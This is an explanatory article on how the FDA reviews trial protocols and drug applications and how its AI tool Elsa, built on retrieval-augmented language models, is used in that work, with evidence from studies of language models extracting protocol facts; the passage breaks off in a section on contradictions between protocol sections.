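# AI-Assisted Review of Clinical Protocols and Drug Applications at the FDA and Other Regulators, and the Safety of Faster Decisions

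## How regulators review trial protocols and drug applications

AI-assisted drug review is the use of artificial intelligence by regulators to search, summarise and compare the documents that companies must file before they test a medicine in people or sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff a tool called Elsa for this work in June 2025. Turow (2026), in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, lists application review among the jobs where the agency is now introducing it. The review procedure is decades older than the tool and has its own legal tests, deadlines and officials who sign off on each decision.

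The FDA makes two main decisions about a new drug. It first decides whether researchers may give the drug to people in a trial and, usually years later, whether a company may sell it. The two decisions are often conflated in public debate as "FDA review", though they rest on different documents and legal tests. The review timeline is 30 days for the trial decision and 6 to 12 months for the sale decision.

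### Whether a trial may start

The sponsor is the company or institution that runs a trial or applies for approval. It begins with laboratory and animal work, usually meets the FDA once for advice, and then files an investigational new drug application, or IND. For a first trial in humans, the FDA (2026) divides the IND into three technical parts. The pharmacology and toxicology part covers what the drug did in animals and in the laboratory. The manufacturing part covers how the sponsor makes the drug and keeps it pure and stable. The clinical part centres on the protocol, which sets out who can enrol, what participants receive, what investigators measure and when the trial must stop.

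Filing starts the 30-day clock. According to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, it ends in either a "safe to proceed" notification or a clinical hold. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the sponsor may begin, so the default favours the trial and a reviewer who wants to stop it has to find the problem in that time.

A clinical hold is an FDA order that a trial may not start or may not continue. While it lasts, nobody may receive the drug in a proposed trial. In a running trial, investigators may not enrol anyone new, and they normally take existing participants off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The head of the responsible review division typically makes the decision. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives five grounds for holding a Phase 1 trial, the small early kind that looks for a safe dose:

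- The trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators lack the training or experience to run it.
- The investigator brochure, which tells trial doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The IND contains too little information to judge the risk.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the trial shuts out men or women who have the disease because they could still have children. Some exceptions apply.

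Weak design is not on that list, so a safe but uninformative Phase 1 trial can go ahead. Design becomes a ground only in Phase 2, where researchers look for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3, where larger trials try to confirm it, and only if the protocol is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives".

The FDA must normally try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before imposing a clinical hold. In archived guidance, the agency reported that discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients. Counts of holds therefore understate how often reviewers change a protocol. When the agency imposes a hold, it explains its reasons in writing within 30 days. The sponsor answers every point, and the FDA then has another 30 days to decide whether the answer is good enough.

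The 30-day review is a small part of the time it takes to start a trial. According to Nguyen, the average gap between the advisory meeting and the IND filing is more than a year. An institutional review board, the ethics committee that protects participants, must also approve the trial, and most boards do so only after the FDA has finished. Karim Mikhail, then acting head of the FDA's biologics centre, says in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors afraid of a hold routinely submit more data than a first trial needs. The FDA (2026) estimates that companies could shorten development by 6 to 12 months by supplying only the manufacturing data that Phase 1 requires. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which reviewers look at parts of an IND as the sponsor finishes them, hoping to find faults before the 30 days begin.

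### What reviewers check in a protocol

Regulators check the starting dose first because a mistake there can injure the first person in the trial. One common method is to calculate it from the dose that animals tolerate. Suppose rats tolerate 50 mg/kg of a drug without harm. Dividing by 6.2, the usual conversion from rat to human, gives about 8 mg/kg. A tenfold safety margin reduces that to 0.8 mg/kg, or roughly 48 mg for a person weighing 60 kg. Misplacing the decimal point by one digit can make the dose ten times too high, which eliminates the safety margin.

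The reviewer then checks how large each dose increase is, how long investigators wait before making it, and what they must see first. One of the FDA's examples of a reason for a hold is a protocol that doses every participant at the same time with a drug that has a high potential for unpredictable acute reactions. If one participant reacts badly an hour later, the others have already received the drug.

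Eligibility rules can be too loose or too strict. If the liver clears a drug and the protocol admits people with liver disease, those people may have far higher levels of it in their bodies than intended. Rules that are too strict keep participants safer, but the trial then produces no data on the older and sicker patients who end up taking the medicine, and their doctors have to guess how it will affect them.

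A protocol's safety tests have to cover the toxic effects that earlier studies found, and another of the FDA's examples is a protocol whose tests do not. If a drug damaged the livers of dogs and the protocol schedules no liver tests, the same damage in people can go unnoticed until they fall ill. Stopping rules state in advance which results end dosing for one participant or for the whole trial. Without them, the decision is left to people who have reasons to continue, and they must make it when the evidence is most confusing.

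Endpoints are the outcomes used to judge the drug. If the endpoint is a laboratory value that has little to do with how patients feel or how long they live, the sponsor can get a positive result for a drug that may do nothing useful. The statistical plan fixes the number of participants and the main analysis before anyone sees the data. A trial with too few participants can miss a real benefit, and too much freedom in the analysis makes a false positive more likely. For example, if a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

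The ethics committee has the main responsibility for checking the consent form. If the form leaves out a known risk, participants have not agreed to what the trial actually involves, and no later analysis can correct that.

Faults in dosing or monitoring can hurt someone within days, while faults in endpoints or statistics may stay hidden for years, until the sponsor applies to sell the drug. The FDA also has less power to make sponsors fix faults in endpoints or statistics. Under *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), the agency's comments on an IND are "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them, so a sponsor can ignore a reviewer's warning about a poor endpoint in a Phase 1 protocol. Checking continues after the trial begins, since *21 CFR 312* (Code of Federal Regulations), the body of rules for INDs, also provides for protocol amendments,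 safety reports and annual reports.

### Whether a company may sell the drug

After Phase 3, the sponsor files a marketing application, which is a new drug application (NDA) for most drugs or a biologics license application (BLA) for products such as vaccines and antibodies. The application contains the full trial reports, the underlying data, the manufacturing record and the proposed label.

A team of specialists reviews a drug application. Physicians assess benefit and harm, and statisticians rerun the main analyses. Toxicologists, clinical pharmacologists and chemists review the parts in their fields, and inspectors may visit factories and trial sites. Each discipline writes a primary review, and a more senior colleague adds a secondary one. A project manager keeps the schedule and deals with the sponsor, a cross-discipline team leader combines the findings, and an official with signatory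 authority makes the decision.

US law requires a sponsor seeking approval to show that its drug is safe for its intended use and to supply "substantial evidence" that it works. This evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. For decades the FDA generally took this to mean two convincing trials. Since 1997 the law has let the agency accept one trial with confirmatory evidence from elsewhere.

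The FDA now commonly approves new drugs on the basis of a single trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined all novel drugs that the agency approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, the most common number of supporting studies was one. By December 2026, the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader was referring to the FDA's "one-trial approval standard" in *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. Checking the protocol matters more when approval depends on a single trial, because there is no second trial to expose a bad endpoint or a chance result.

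The FDA's review timetable comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, under which companies pay fees and the agency commits to act on applications by set goal dates. User fees from all the industries the agency regulates now supply nearly half its funding, according to *FDA* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. The report also describes long-running trouble recruiting, retaining and training staff. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* lists the current goal dates, each of which the agency aims to meet for 90% of applications. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition.

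| Application | Clock starts | Standard | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA for a new molecular entity (an active ingredient new to the US market), or original BLA | 60 days after receipt | 10 months (about 12 from receipt) | 6 months (about 8 from receipt) |
| Other original NDA | On receipt | 10 months | 6 months |
| Resubmission after a refusal, minor changes (Class 1) | On receipt | 2 months | 2 months |
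| Resubmission after a refusal, larger changes (Class 2) | On receipt | 6 months | 6 months |

For a new molecular entity, the first 60 days are a filing period in which the FDA checks whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is not, the agency can refuse to file it. By day 74 the FDA sends the sponsor a letter with any early concerns and the planned schedule. The review team meets internally around the middle of the review, and the project manager generally calls the sponsor within two weeks to pass on significant problems and major safety concerns. The team later holds a late-cycle meeting with the sponsor. For some drugs the FDA also asks an advisory committee of outside experts for its opinion, at least two months before the goal date in a standard review and at least six weeks before it in a priority review.

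FDA reviewers have less time to read an application than its goal date suggests. The agency intends to finish primary and secondary reviews before the late-cycle meeting. When there is no advisory committee, that meeting generally takes place at least three months before the goal date in a standard review and two months before it in a priority review. This leaves about nine months from receipt for the detailed work in a standard review and about six in a priority review. A major amendment, such as a new safety study, may extend the goal date by three months, but only once in each cycle.

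The FDA is due to act on the application by the goal date. It may approve the drug, sometimes on condition that the sponsor runs further studies or restricts how doctors use it. Otherwise it refuses approval for now and sends a complete response letter listing what the sponsor must fix. The sponsor can then resubmit or give up. Some sponsors withdraw their applications before a decision.

The FDA usually meets its review deadlines. It met all 10 of its review goals for applications from fiscal year 2024 and, as of 30 September 2025, was meeting 8 of 10 for fiscal year 2025, with many reviews still open. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives a median approval time of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, compared with an average review of more than 29 months in 1992.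 Those medians match the goal dates for new molecular entities almost exactly, which suggests that the FDA tends to use the time it has. The current arrangement expires on 30 September 2027, and Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* describes the proposed successor, which would run through fiscal year 2032.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a harmful or useless drug, or delay or refuse a good one. Either error can lead to deaths. A useless drug also harms patients, who suffer its side effects, pay for it, and may take it instead of something that works. The FDA can make the same errors with trials by letting a dangerous protocol through or holding up a sound one.

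Wrongful approvals are easier to notice than wrongful rejections or delays. Doctors report injuries, the agency adds warnings, and sometimes the company withdraws the drug. Detecting a harm can still take years, because trials are too small to catch rare side effects. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial that treats 1,000 people has only a 63% chance of seeing even one case, and one case is weak evidence that the drug caused it. When people die waiting for a drug that later turns out to work, nobody reports their deaths as a result of the wait.

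That makes claims about wrongful delay hard to check. The Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA sends too many complete response letters for "ultimately approvable applications", and names manufacturing and factory problems as a leading cause. It may be right about some of them, but an eventual approval does not show that the first refusal was a mistake, since the sponsor may have fixed a real fault in between. To count the errors, someone would have to go through the letters and judge which faults mattered.

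A stricter standard of evidence reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful delays, and a looser one does the reverse. Deadlines may also shift this balance, and researchers have tested this on past approvals. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence or a better reading of the evidence already in the file. The strongest argument for giving reviewers AI is that it could help them read that evidence better. The main worry is that a tool that misreads a file quickly can add to either error.

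### Language models, hallucinations and agents

A language model is an AI system that generates text. Developers train it on large amounts of writing to predict what comes next. It can then summarise a document, compare two versions of it or answer questions about it. A reviewer might give the model a 200-page protocol and ask which visits include a liver test.

A hallucination is a statement or reference that the model produces with no basis in its sources. In that example, the model might list a liver test at week four that the protocol does not contain. Protocols often schedule such tests, so the reviewer will not notice the error without opening the protocol.

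An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out several steps of a task by itself. It might search a database for earlier studies of a drug, extract the doses, and draft a table comparing them with the new protocol. An error in the search then passes into the table, where it is harder to spot. When the FDA offered such tools to all its staff, it described agentic AI as systems that plan, reason and execute "multi-step actions", with built-in guidelines that include human oversight. The technology does not guarantee that oversight, so whoever runs an agent has to choose to include it.

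An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", and the FDA (2026) began doing so in new public documents on 16 November. The order changes only the name, so SI covers whatever counts as artificial intelligence under U.S. Code's *Definitions*, which broadly means machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans define. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that outside government, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The FDA (2026) applies SI to technology "formerly known as artificial intelligence", including the software its reviewers use for summaries. Statutes and existing guidance keep the old term, so anyone searching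 the agency's documents needs both.

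## The AI tools FDA reviewers use and how they work

### From single-purpose software to Elsa

Before Elsa, the FDA had software for particular jobs. The annual list of AI projects for 2024 from its parent department, Health and Human Services, included an FDA project to automate parts of bioequivalence assessment, which tests whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream the way the original does. Another entry covered the facilities named in drug master files, the confidential documents in which suppliers describe how and where they make an ingredient. Tools like these handle one kind of record, and reviewers cannot ask them questions their designers did not plan for.

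The FDA's drug centre, the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), built its own language-model program, CDER GPT, before the rest of the agency had a shared tool. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice in July 2026 that Elsa grew out of this program. She said the agency expanded it with a retrieval system to reduce hallucinations and tailored the document collections to each centre. In 2025, an HHS spokesperson called the FDA's earlier attempts at in-house models a "failure". The spokesperson did not name the models, and no test results for CDER GPT appear to be public, so it is hard to know how well it worked when the agency began building Elsa from it.

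On 8 May 2025 the FDA announced that it had completed its first pilot of generative AI for scientific reviewers. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said he was "blown away" by the results and told every centre to be on a common system by 30 June. The announcement (FDA, 2025) quoted one enthusiastic reviewer but did not give the number of participants or an error rate. The agency also promised that the system would be "integrated with FDA's internal data platforms" by the June deadline. Nearly a year later, it was only beginning to connect Elsa to its consolidated submission data.

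The FDA launched Elsa on 2 June, four weeks early. It described Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarising, open to all employees, and credited in-house experts with the launch. *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026), a column for companies that run trials, reports that the consulting firm Deloitte built the tool. Elsa ran on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic.

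The first version of Elsa had less access to FDA files than its launch announcement implied. The agency said that Elsa gave employees a secure way "to access internal documents". But a reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, published that July, said it had no access to agency files and no links between centres. The reviewer attributed this to concern for patient privacy and a reluctance to let Anthropic's engineers see the files. Both accounts can be true if Elsa could read whatever users gave it but could not retrieve files itself. The FDA's later statements support that reading, since they describe staff uploading documents by hand into each chat.

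### How Elsa answers a question

Elsa uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model first fetches passages from a chosen document library and then answers from them. The FDA has not published the details, but Chew and Yang list the main parts: stores of FDA documents, embedding models, vector databases and prompt templates. These parts are standard, so it is still possible to describe roughly how Elsa processes a question.

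To prepare the documents, the software first cuts each one into passages, perhaps a few paragraphs long. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the database stores the vector. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers even when they share few words, so the vector for "hepatic panel" is close to the one for "liver test".

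A reviewer might ask at which visits a protocol requires liver tests. The embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the database finds the passages nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. In an invented example with two-number vectors, the question is (0.6, 0.8), a passage on blood chemistry is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage on packaging is (1, 0). All three have length 1, so each cosine equals the dot product. The blood-chemistry passage scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the packaging passage scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The software keeps only the highest-scoring passages.

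Next, the software inserts those passages and the question into a prompt template, a prewritten set of instructions. The instructions might require the model to use only the supplied text and cite a passage for every statement. The model's answer might list the liver tests the protocol schedules at screening, week 2 and week 8, with a citation beside each visit. The reviewer then opens the cited passages and checks that they match the answer.

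At a conference in June 2025, Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, said that Elsa "forces citations" when staff work on documents and therefore "can't hallucinate". He later told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that this was true only when staff queried a document library. When they used the model without one, he said, it could hallucinate like any other language model.

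Requiring the model to cite its source ensures that the answer points to a passage, but the passage may not support the answer. The model can misread a crowded visit table and write "week 4" where the protocol has "week 8", and still cite the table. A reviewer who checks the citation can catch that error, but omissions are harder to catch. If the protocol also requires a test at week 12 but the search ranks that passage too low, the model never receives it. The list of required tests will then be incomplete even if every citation is accurate.

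Without a document library, the model has nothing to search or cite. It answers from its training data, which cannot include a confidential protocol that a sponsor filed last week. It may do better on general questions about regulation, but only up to the date when its training data ends. Two days after the launch, an FDA official told RAPS (2025) that Elsa had only public data through April 2024, so without a document library it would have had no information about a guidance document from early 2025. The reviewer who spoke to NOTUS said that colleagues had searched the FDA's network for a guidance that Elsa had invented.

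The model must also weigh the evidence it retrieves. Turow reports that Steven Musser, who oversees food research at the FDA, said at a conference in May 2026 that a tool may report that 100 papers describe a substance as dangerous and three do not, without considering whether the three were better studies. Musser also warned that answers can change from one query to the next. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and rewording a question changes its vector, which can change the passages retrieved. Two reviewers who ask about the same protocol may therefore receive different lists.

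### Agents and the switch from Claude to Gemini

The FDA issued versions 2.0 and 3.0 in the months after the launch. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes them as incremental improvements that still required staff to gather and enter data by hand. The agency made a larger change on 1 December 2025, when it gave all employees tools for building AI agents.

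The FDA said these agents could draw on "various AI models" and would help with meeting management, pre-market reviews, validation of reviews, monitoring of products already on sale, inspections and administration. Use was voluntary. The agency also opened a two-month contest in which staff would build agents and show them at an internal science event in January 2026. According to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*, an FDA spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said that agents do not make regulatory decisions. The contest and the word "exploratory" suggest that the FDA was still looking for good uses when it released the tools, so the list of tasks is better evidence of what the agency hoped agents would do than of what they were doing.

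Three months later, Elsa lost its original model, Claude, because of a dispute unrelated to drug review. Anthropic had refused to give the Defense Department unrestricted use of Claude and wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, PBS reported.

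The following Monday, 2 March, HHS emailed staff that they could no longer log in to Claude through the department's systems, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. One FDA employee could still use Claude through Elsa shortly afterwards, but a banner on an internal website said Google's Gemini would "become the primary model going forward". Both models were available for the time being, and the banner encouraged staff to start trying Gemini.

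That employee was unhappy about the change, saying that the FDA had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was by far the most useful model for study reviews, regulatory writing and statistical code. This is one person's opinion from the week of the change, so it doesn't show how Gemini performed once staff had adjusted. HHS had not answered Fierce Biotech's questions about the effect on the FDA's work when *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* was published.

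When the FDA moved Elsa from Claude to Gemini, it probably had less to rebuild than Chew and Yang suggest. They argue that the whole retrieval system needed re-engineering and fresh validation because its developers had tuned it to Claude. In the usual design, however, the stored documents and their vectors do not depend on the model that writes the answer, so the FDA could have kept them. The prompt templates may have needed rewriting, since two models can respond quite differently to the same instructions. Chew and Yang are more convincing about validation, because if someone had measured how often Elsa answered correctly with Claude, the result would not carry over to Gemini.

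Elsa's cloud provider also changed. At launch, Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) reported, based on details from the FDA, that Elsa ran in Amazon Web Services' GovCloud, a service for sensitive government data. By May 2026 the agency was describing Elsa as a Google Cloud system. Athni writes that even the first version ran on Google Cloud, but the launch-day account is more reliable.

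| Date | Release or change | Model | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Elsa launched | Claude | Amazon GovCloud |
| December 2025 | Tools for building agents | "Various AI models" | "GovCloud" |
| March 2026 | Change of main model begins | Claude and Gemini, with Gemini to become primary | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Elsa 4.0 and HALO | Gemini, according to Athni; the FDA's announcement names no model | Google Cloud |

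FDA staff also have access to ChatGPT, a general chatbot separate from Elsa. 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT* reported that HHS had told all its employees they would get it, and the department confirmed in March 2026 that the enterprise version of ChatGPT remained available for authorised work. There is no public sign that the FDA has built ChatGPT into Elsa. A reviewer who uses it separately does not get Elsa's document libraries or forced citations.

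### What Elsa 4.0 added

The FDA announced Elsa 4.0 on 6 May 2026. Its new features include custom agents, document generation, numerical analysis with charts, web search, dictation, better search of large document collections and the conversion of scanned pages into searchable text. Conversion matters for old applications because a text search cannot find words in a scanned image. It can also introduce errors. For example, if the software misses a faint decimal point, a dose of 1.5 mg becomes 15 mg.

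With a custom agent, a reviewer can write the instructions for a repeated job once and reuse them. For example, an agent might find the previous version of each amended protocol, compare the two and draft a table of the changes. The reviewer doesn't have to ask for each step, but a gap in the instructions can affect every use. If the instructions don't mention stopping rules, each table may omit changes to those rules.

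Elsa could already draft text, so document generation presumably means it can now assemble a complete file, such as a memo or a section of a review. The FDA has not said whether Elsa must cite a source for each statement in these files, as Walsh said it did when answering staff questions about a document library. Readers would need these citations more in a ten-page memo than in a short chat answer, because there is more to check and the reader may not be the person who requested it.

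The agency also connects its models to databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. Vector search is good at finding passages on a subject but poor at producing complete lists. If a reviewer wants every IND filed for a compound since 2018, the five passages closest in meaning to the request are not enough. With MCP, a small program attached to the database gives the model a list of available operations, such as a search by compound name. The model requests one, the program runs it, and the model answers from the records returned.

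Sridhar Mantha, then the FDA's acting chief information officer, said in May 2026 that the agency uses MCP with retrieval to combine information from specific datasets "with full traceability", in Turow's paraphrase. It does so without training the model on proprietary data. Software can record each request and each result separately, so an auditor could later see which records the model received. The auditor would still have to check whether the answer represented those records correctly.

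Of Elsa's features, web search seems the hardest to reconcile with the FDA's earlier statements. In June 2025, Walsh told RAPS he was unsure whether Elsa would ever get a live internet connection. He called internet exposure a big security risk and said a connected system holding sensitive agency documents might accidentally share a company's proprietary information. Eleven months later, the FDA announced "web search through a secure web access feature" and said in the same release that Elsa "is not connected to the internet".

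The two statements can both be true if Elsa does not connect to the open web directly. The agency wrote that Elsa can use "refreshed secure web data", which might mean a regularly updated copy of selected pages, or a separate service that runs the search and returns the results. Walsh's doubt about a live connection may therefore still be strictly correct, but reviewers can now use Elsa to look up guidance documents published after the model's training ended. The security question has narrowed to whether search phrases leave the FDA's systems, which the agency has not explained. A phrase can reveal confidential information, such as the name of an undisclosed compound next to a suspected side effect.

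### From uploaded files to agency data

The FDA announced the HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data) platform on the same day as Elsa 4.0. It combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data from all the agency's centres. "Previously, FDA staff would bring data to Elsa," Walsh said. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data."

According to the rest of the announcement, the FDA had finished consolidating the data but had only begun to connect HALO to Elsa. Walsh himself said that Elsa would "soon" become the main way into the agency's systems. Hogan Lovells (2026), a law firm that advises companies on FDA matters, also noted uncertainty about the rollout. In May 2026, then, the FDA was still building the connection described as "sits on top of our data", and it has published no date for completing it.

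Athni gives an example of how the connection could help in medical device review. A reviewer assessing a new surgical implant may need the company's earlier submissions, the FDA's clearances of similar devices, the results of the main clinical study, and reports of injuries from devices already in use. These records are in different systems, which the reviewer has traditionally had to search one by one. With HALO connected, the reviewer could search them all by asking Elsa one question. A drug reviewer could look for earlier toxicity findings on a compound in the same way.

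The change also means that software, rather than the reviewer, chooses what the model reads. When reviewers uploaded the files themselves, they knew what was in the library and could notice if a study was missing. HALO selects from a far larger collection, and a reviewer may not know what it left out. Outdated versions are a particular risk. A protocol that the sponsor has amended four times exists in five nearly identical copies, and their passages on liver tests will score almost the same in a vector search. Unless the system filters by date or status, the model may answer from a testing schedule that the sponsor has already replaced. Such filters are routine in document search, and the FDA may well use them, but it has not described them.

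Athni raises a related worry that an error in retrieval or synthesis, which used to affect only a single query, can now spread through a review. This seems most likely with agents and generated documents.

HALO limits which data each employee can see. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Mantha as saying that the data is "compartmentalized and segmented by center". The agency also uses what it calls tenant-and-persona tools to control which centre's data a person can reach. These controls limit access between centres, but do not necessarily keep rival companies' files apart within one centre. As of May 2026, the platform did not include electronic health records or other outside data, so Elsa worked with what companies and others had already sent to the agency.

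The FDA does not appear to have announced a numbered version after 4.0. By late July 2026, Makary, Walsh and Mantha had all left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority, but Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who now led the agency-wide effort. She had noticed that FDA officials speaking about AI at recent conferences represented individual divisions, and thought the agency might be returning to separate tools for separate departments. HALO is meant to give all the centres one platform, so it would lose much of its purpose if that happened.

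### What staff use it for, and how many do

When the FDA launched Elsa, it said it was already using the tool to speed up reviews of clinical protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and choose which sites to inspect first. The agency said Elsa could summarise adverse events (harms that patients experience while taking a drug) to help reviewers assess the drug's safety, compare drug labels, and write code for databases used in nonclinical work.

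Officials and former officials have since described other uses. The Office of New Drugs can use Elsa to compile a product's regulatory submission history, which may span many years, according to Fakhouri. Staff use it to summarise industry comments on proposed policies. Walsh said in June 2025 that they were also using it to remove private information from adverse-event reports before publication. Outside drug review, FDA scientists use AI to help judge from published studies whether a substance is toxic.

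Most of this work is finding, condensing and rearranging text. In a July 2025 CNN interview cited by NOTUS, Makary said that most staff were using Elsa for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings. The launch announcement a month earlier had given a more ambitious picture. Fakhouri does not believe that the FDA uses the technology for final decisions. But even the modest uses can affect a decision. For example, a summary of adverse events that left out two cases of liver failure would mislead a reviewer who relied on it.

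The FDA has published two figures for how many people use Elsa. In June 2025, weeks after the launch, Walsh said that about 6,000 employees were using it each week on average. In December 2025, the FDA said that more than 70% of staff had used it voluntarily, according to internal data. These figures don't show whether use grew, because the first is a weekly average and the second could include people who tried Elsa only once. Both also cover the whole agency, including inspectors and administrators, so they don't show what share of drug reviewers use Elsa or how many use it to review protocols or marketing applications.

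The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found that the number of AI uses the FDA reported in the HHS inventory rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. An entry in the inventory can be anything from an early plan to a working system. According to Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*, most of the listed uses at the FDA and three other HHS agencies were not yet deployed, and the think tank cautioned that some of the increase might come from new reporting requirements. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* found that the 2025 inventory had dropped the codes that let readers match an entry to the previous year's, and that many fields were blank.

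The FDA's announcements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge Elsa's role in drug reviews. They give no error rate for any version, and the announcement of Elsa 4.0 does not identify the model behind it. They also do not state how many agents staff have built since December 2025 or which review steps use them. The agency's phrase "pre-market reviews" could cover an agent that sorts an application's files into folders or one that drafts the analysis of deaths in the main trial.

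## Checking a trial protocol with a language model

The FDA credits Elsa with faster protocol reviews, but there appears to be no published test of Elsa on real trial protocols. According to Turow, the agency has an internal framework, REN Bench, that checks language-model output against its own datasets, but no results from it seem to be public. The best evidence comes from tests of other models on public protocols, drug labels and guidance documents. FDA scientists took part in three of these tests.

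"Review this protocol" covers several tasks, and a model can do well at one and badly at another.

| Task | What the model receives | What it returns | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract facts | The protocol and a list of items to find | Doses, endpoints, eligibility rules and a visit schedule | Every item, copied exactly and matched to the right group and visit |
| Find contradictions | The protocol and related documents, such as the statistical plan | Pairs of passages that conflict | Seeing that two distant passages concern the same thing, and knowing which differences are deliberate |
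| Compare with other documents | The protocol plus FDA guidance or the sponsor's earlier filings | Departures from the guidance and changes since the last filing | The right documents, in the right versions, and a complete comparison |
| Judge the design | All of these documents | An opinion on whether the trial can answer its question | Medical and statistical judgement about this disease and this drug |

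The tasks lower in the table are also harder to grade. Anyone with the protocol can check a dose, but two good statisticians may disagree about an endpoint.

### Doses, endpoints and visit schedules

In *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the protocols and statistical plans of 15 public trials, with a median length of 178 pages per set. They asked it for nine facts about each trial, such as its sample size and primary endpoint, and one of the researchers checked the answers against the documents. The model was right 95% of the time. In one error, it placed a trial in Japan because the participants were healthy adults of Japanese descent, although the only site was in the United States. In another, it failed to find a planned sample size of 34,000 and offered to search further.

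Most protocols give these nine facts in an opening synopsis, so the task was fairly easy. The model made more consequential mistakes with statistical details. For an HIV vaccine trial, it reported a two-sided test when the plan specified a one-sided test. At the usual 5% level, a two-sided test needs a result 1.96 standard errors from zero, while a one-sided test needs only 1.645. A vaccine with a result of 1.8 standard errors would therefore succeed under the real plan but fail under the one the model described.

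Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, tried to extract far more from 23 public protocols, including dose changes, storage conditions and full visit schedules. They work for Banting Health AI and were testing their own retrieval system, which scored 87.8%, compared with 62.6% for GPT-4o when given the whole protocol.

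Retrieval probably doesn't explain most of that gap. The higher score came from a version that used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and improved prompts. An earlier version with OpenAI models from GPT-4o's generation scored 69.6%. That leaves about 7 of the 25 percentage points for retrieval and its more specific prompts.

Retrieval did worse on eligibility rules: the best retrieval system scored 84.7%, while GPT-4o scored 90.6% when it read the full text. Babaeipour and colleagues attribute the gap to the length of the lists, because their embedding model could handle only 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, at a time. A reviewer who asks such a system for all the exclusion criteria may get only part of the list.

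Visit schedules cause a different problem because they are usually large tables with merged cells that run over several pages. Once software has stripped away the column headings, a reader can't tell that a tick belongs to "week 8". The company's system turned those pages into images and gave them to a model that can read pictures. It scored 92.7%, against 55.2% for GPT-4o working from text.

GPT-4o produced these scores by grading every output from 0 to 5 on how much of a reference answer it recovered, so they don't show the share of facts each system got right. "Allergic rhinitis" in place of "perennial allergic rhinitis" scored 4, although the missing word could decide who enters a trial. The grader also ignored extra information unless it contradicted the reference, misrepresented something or created a safety risk, so the study gives no reliable rate of false findings. Other models helped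 write the reference answers, and human reviewers agreed with 59 of the 64 they checked.

People make mistakes at this work too. The same company asked 13 trial coordinators to extract information with and without an AI draft to correct. They scored 46% on adverse-event definitions without the draft and 76% with it. Without it, they often left difficult fields blank, and one dropped a digit from a trial's registration number. They did slightly better alone on eligibility rules, at 97% against 94%, though each of these figures comes from ten tasks or fewer. FDA reviewers have more training than most coordinators, but a fair test of Elsa would still have to measure how much they miss without it.

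### Contradictions between sections

Suppose a protocol's synopsis requires dosing to stop when a liver enzyme reaches three times the upper limit of normal, but its safety section sets the threshold at five times. An investigator might follow either one. A model that could reliably find such conflicts would be very useful in a 30-day review.

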